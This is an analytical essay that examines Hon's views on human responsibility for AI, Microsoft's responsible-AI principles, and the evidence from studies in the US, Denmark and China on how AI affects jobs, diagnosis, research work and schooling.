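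The reply does not justify the assurance that there is nothing in the machine to worry about. Convicting Morris did not repair any computers. People are mostly blamed after the harm is done, and if the harm were large enough, blaming them would be little comfort. The prospect of blame also gives the responsible people a reason to worry about the machine beforehand. To stay with Hon's animal, a model that has learned its behaviour is more like a live horse than a dead one. The owner may have to pay if it kicks somebody, and so has good reason to find out whether it kicks. Omohundro wanted machines with cooperative goals built into them, as well as laws and the means to enforce them.

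### Microsoft's six principles

According to the same Microsoft feature, from about 2019, Hon was one of many experts who wanted ethical safeguards and regulation, though his argument did not require them. He said scientists and policymakers should ask what computers should do as well as what they can do. His main concern was still the motives of the people who develop and use the technology.

Microsoft printed six principles with the interview. They are the company's and not Hon's own. According to Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, they grew out of a set from 2016 and reached their current form in *The Future Computed*, a book the company released in 2018. In the version next to Hon's interview, AI systems should:

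- treat all people fairly;
- empower everyone and engage people;
- perform reliably and safely;
- be understandable;
- be secure and respect privacy;
- have "algorithmic accountability".

Read literally, all six items set standards for systems, and none gives a person a duty. This is odd beside an interview in which Hon holds people responsible for how AI develops. The last item is also unclear, because an algorithm can't be accountable to anyone. Microsoft's *Empowering responsible AI practices* has wording that fits Hon's view much better: "People should be accountable for AI systems."

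Ralph Haupter, then president of Microsoft Asia, gives the fullest version in *AI is built on trust* (2018). He holds the people who design and deploy AI accountable for how it operates, and wants people to play a critical part in deciding when and how to deploy it. Most of what he asks of them concerns how the system behaves. For example, it should give the same medical recommendation to everyone with similar symptoms. Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* adds that the company has turned the principles into internal rules for developing and deploying AI. Microsoft wrote these rules for itself, so they are no substitute for the regulation Hon wanted.

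Haupter's principle on reliability is the hardest to reconcile with Hon's argument. It calls for rigorous testing, so that systems respond safely to unanticipated situations and do not "evolve in ways that are inconsistent ...". Haupter published this in April 2018, and seven months later Hon told Huizinga that people should regulate the human and not worry about the machine.

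## Work and education: what Hon expects, in China and beyond

Keeping people responsible for AI would not save many jobs. A bank could make one manager responsible for a system that had replaced fifty clerks. Hon therefore needs a separate argument about jobs, but he has never set one out in full. He has said little in public about unemployment, so readers have to piece his argument together from remarks in several interviews.

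### A reconstruction of the jobs argument

Hon's argument that AI will change jobs but not eliminate them comes mostly from the feature that Microsoft published in about 2019. In this argument, AI takes over repetitive tasks, such as watching a production line or cataloguing information, which gives workers time for "more rewarding tasks" that use their creativity. Workers still add something the machine lacks, because "everything starts with us".

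Hon came closest to stating that conclusion when he said "AI can augment what we do, but it cannot replace us", using a contrast that Linn and Huizinga had suggested to him earlier. He expected pessimists to remain unconvinced because people have feared new technology for generations, and he cited a 1950 *Time* cover story about whether machines would one day replace people.

In 1950 "computer" was still a job title for people who did calculations by hand, and electronic computers ended that job. Many of those people found other work, including programming the new machines. This fits Hon's argument if he means that there will be enough work for people in general, but not if he means that people in a given occupation can expect to stay in it.

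In the Asian Scientist interview of January 2017, Hon also said that companies could build chatbots to "take the place of phone-based customer support", and that a bot would pass the customer to a human operator when it had no answer. The remaining operators would get the harder questions, consistent with Hon's argument, but a company would need fewer operators unless customers started asking many more questions.

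Microsoft's feature lists five companies that worked with Hon's laboratory, but does not quote him on them. China Asset Management was testing AI to help its staff decide what to buy and sell. The drug maker Pfizer and Peking Union Medical College Hospital were developing a system to help specialists identify fungal infections. The shipping line OOCL used a model to manage its ships and containers. Pearson had an app that adapted English lessons to each Chinese student, and the insurer China Taiping had jointly developed investment funds that run on AI.

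These are odd examples of relief from drudgery, because picking investments and diagnosing infections take judgment, which Hon counts among people's strengths. Staff at China Asset Management and Peking Union were to keep the final decision, so both cases are augmentation, but the machine was helping with the interesting part of the job. Only OOCL has a published figure. Ralph Haupter reported in Microsoft's *Brave New World* (2018) that AI was saving the company 10 million US dollars a year. Those savings could have come from fuel, port fees or wages, and only savings on wages would matter much to the staff. Microsoft did not report what employees at any of the five did with the time they gained.

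### Seven hours a week

Better evidence on time savings comes from scientists. Hon told students at Tsinghua University that AI and big data had already done a great deal to shorten research. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

People can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In 2025 the evaluation group METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved enormously since then, and the scientists are probably right that they save time, but nobody timed their work.

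About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

This partly supports Hon's view, since scientists with more time do seem to end up with more ideas. But a scientist who already has many untested ideas gains little from another one, and the best use of the seven hours may be at the laboratory bench, doing the slow, repetitive work that AI was meant to free people from. Some of the new hypotheses may also have come from the AI. If so, people are doing routine work to test AI-generated ideas, which is the reverse of what Hon expected.

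Scientists are also unusually free to decide how to use a spare hour, whereas in a call centre the employer decides and may prefer to pay for fewer hours.

### Whether the person still adds anything

Hon's formula suggests that people and AI do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, a small but real loss.

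Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better alone. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached only 69%. People who are good at a task can apparently tell when to ignore the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

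Combining people and AI reduced performance on decision tasks. Combinations did better on creative tasks, but only about a tenth of the results concerned these, and the gain could be due to chance. The result on decisions is a problem for Hon, who had said that AI's highest value lay in helping people make better decisions. The experiments predate today's models, but progress since then makes the problem worse, because AI now outperforms people on many more tasks.

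Later trials with doctors show the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested a more carefully designed collaboration, in which the system compared the clinician's reasoning with its own and commented on the differences. Clinicians who worked with it scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI gave the first opinion, compared with 75% for those with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Good design can therefore make clinicians much more useful in the collaboration, though in this trial those working with the AI still did not outscore the AI alone.

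AI has since far outperformed doctors on some simulated cases. In October 2026 Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, a study in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through such cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Microsoft did not test the AI and physicians working together, so the study is not direct evidence against AI + HI.

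It does allow a rough estimate of how much a physician could add. In every 100 of the very hard cases, the AI gets 17 wrong. If the physician is as likely to solve those as any others, he or she would get about six of them right. A pair that always chose the correct diagnosis when either had it would therefore reach 89%. But if the physician overturned more than six of the AI's correct diagnoses, the pair would do worse than the AI alone. Six is probably generous, since a case the AI gets wrong is likely to be hard for a person too. On the other hand, the two might discuss a case and reach a diagnosis that neither would have reached alone.

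Physicians are still needed to examine patients, explain the options and carry out treatment, and a simulated case includes little of that. But their value comes increasingly from tasks other than diagnosis, and Hon's formula, which emphasizes better decisions, describes this poorly.

### Coding agents and software companies

In the abstract of his 2026 lecture, Hon called software development the "first killer application" of large language models in business, because AI agents can now write code. He also raised the possibility that AI will "eat software", a play on the investor Marc Andreessen's 2011 remark that software was eating the world. Hon meant that AI might compress or replace "thin layers" of software that companies rent over the internet. A program for approving holidays, for example, is little more than a form attached to a database. A firm that can ask an agent to build one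 has less reason to pay a monthly fee for it.

Hon was writing there about replacing products, and the abstract does not mention employment. Programmers' jobs depend on how much more software people will want when it gets cheaper, which he doesn't discuss. Suppose ten programmers each finish one feature a week, and agents let each finish two. The company needs only five programmers if it still wants ten features a week, but fifteen if it wants thirty. In both cases the programmers move from typing code to deciding what to build and checking the result, as Hon says they should, but in the first case half of them lose their jobs.

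Hon told business leaders that their main challenge was to redesign work, organisations, products and "moats", the advantages that protect a company from its competitors. The findings on scientists suggest starting with how work is reviewed. If agents produce code faster than people can review it, hiring more people to instruct agents will only add to the code waiting for review. Hon ended the abstract by saying that the future belongs to those who can combine AI's capability with human judgment, though he doesn't say how many people that will be.

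### What has happened to employment

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for millions of American workers. After generative AI spread in late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Employment of software developers of that age had fallen nearly 20% from its peak by July 2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and the researchers found no such fall where people mostly use it to augment their own work.

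This partly supports Hon's view. His distinction between augmentation and replacement matters for employment, and experienced workers seem to have something AI lacks. But AI does not free up time for creative work for young people who aren't hired in the first place.

The cause is still open to dispute. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began cutting back at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company, which rules out causes that affect everyone at a company equally, but not a company's decision to spend less on junior programmers in particular.

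Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and linked the answers to official records. They found that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours through 2024, although users saved about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Both studies could be right, since an employer can stop recruiting graduates without changing the pay or hours of existing staff. Neither study covers the agents Hon was writing about in 2026, which do much more of a job than the chatbots of 2024 could.

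Good employment data are harder to find for China, where Hon spent most of his career. Yu Jiantuo (俞建拖) and Li Qiwen (李奇文) reported in 2018, for the China Development Research Foundation, that some manufacturers in Zhejiang, Guangdong and Jiangsu had cut their workforce by 30–40% in three years through automation. These companies were largely responding to rising wages and a shortage of workers, so the cuts may not have left many people unemployed. Yu and Li also cited a Boston Consulting Group forecast for Chinese finance, the industry of two of Microsoft's five examples. It predicted that by 2027 AI would eliminate about 390,000 positions and save 27% of working time in the jobs it did not disrupt. The forecast therefore includes both the extra time Hon describes and job losses in the same industry.

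More recent Chinese work on AI and jobs contains more warnings than measurements. Lu and Gui (2025), in *Impact analysis of artificial intelligence technology on employment and income in China*, expect AI to widen income gaps and make it harder for disadvantaged groups to find work. Li Tao and Luo Ao (2026), in *智能时代的就业生态韧性建构* ("Building a resilient employment ecosystem for the intelligent age"), conclude from 405 questionnaires and 40 interviews that AI breaks up old jobs and makes new ones possible. Such evidence can show what people think is happening, but not how many jobs China has gained or lost. The labour economist Cai Fang, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, considers some disruption inevitable and wants China to improve its welfare system and reform household registration, which ties many public services to a person's home district.

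*人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* ("AI's self-learning ability, the shock to employment and legal working hours"), a theoretical paper by Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026), comes closest to addressing the weak point in Hon's argument. It builds on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines take over some tasks but the economy also creates new tasks that people do better, which can make up for the lost jobs. Hon's hope for more rewarding work relies on the same mechanism. When the model also assumes that AI can learn by itself, the outlook for jobs gets worse. This makes sense, because people can't count on keeping a new task for long if a machine can learn it too. Bai and colleagues propose shortening the legal working week in planned stages. Workers would still gain time from AI, but as leisure, and more of them would keep a job.

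### Training researchers, and what is left for schools

Hon has described in detail how his laboratory trained researchers, but his published interviews contain no plan for schools. He said on the Microsoft Research podcast that when Microsoft opened the laboratory in 1998, China had no established computer science researchers to hire, so the laboratory had to help train them. Senior staff, including Hon, took professorships at leading Chinese universities and supervised doctoral students, who finished their coursework and then spent two or three years in the laboratory. Internships ran all year, while those elsewhere usually lasted a summer, and there were about 1.5 interns for every employee.

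The laboratory had trained more than 4,500 students as interns, according to slides from Microsoft (2014). By 2018, Hon said, former members included more than 30 professors at Chinese universities and more than 50 founders of start-ups, five of them worth over a billion dollars. The laboratory picked very able students, many of whom would have done well anywhere, but Hon's account of why the training worked is plausible. Students learned research by doing it for years beside skilled researchers, and he encouraged them to take risks and not to worry about applications yet.

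He also taught people who were not going to be researchers. Schwarzman College (清华大学苏世民书院), a graduate college at Tsinghua, reported that he led a course called "Data, Computing and the Human Future" for students from all disciplines. The students wrote programs, visited Microsoft and did group projects in fields such as public health and finance. This fits his view, from the 2016 abstract, that people need to know what AI can and can't do.

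Hon's colleagues Pan and Cui went further in *AI for Good*, an article from the same laboratory. They want every school to teach computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into steps that a machine could follow. They list unemployment and inequality first among the challenges AI brings, and cite a 2017 McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate 49% of the work in 820 American occupations. Hon may agree, but he has not said so in his interviews.

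Schools may still need to make children memorise, even though Hon no longer counts memory or fast arithmetic as a mark of intelligence. He wants people to supply judgment, and a student who knows no chemistry can't tell that an AI's answer about chemistry is wrong.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when students hand over the work too early. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students who used it as an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse in a later exam where no one could use it. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers. They did even better in practice and scored about the same in the exam as students who had practised without AI. So an app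 like Pearson's could help students or hold them back, depending on whether it makes them do the thinking.

Junior employees face the same difficulty. The economist Luis Garicano told Bloomberg Businessweek that AI had replaced a large amount of repetitive work and, with it, opportunities for newcomers to learn on the job. A young programmer who fixes dull bugs for two years is learning how software fails. Hon's laboratory took on students because it wanted researchers later, and it was able to wait. A company that hires juniors mainly for what they produce this year has less reason to hire them once an agent can do the work, even if that leaves it short of experienced people in ten years.
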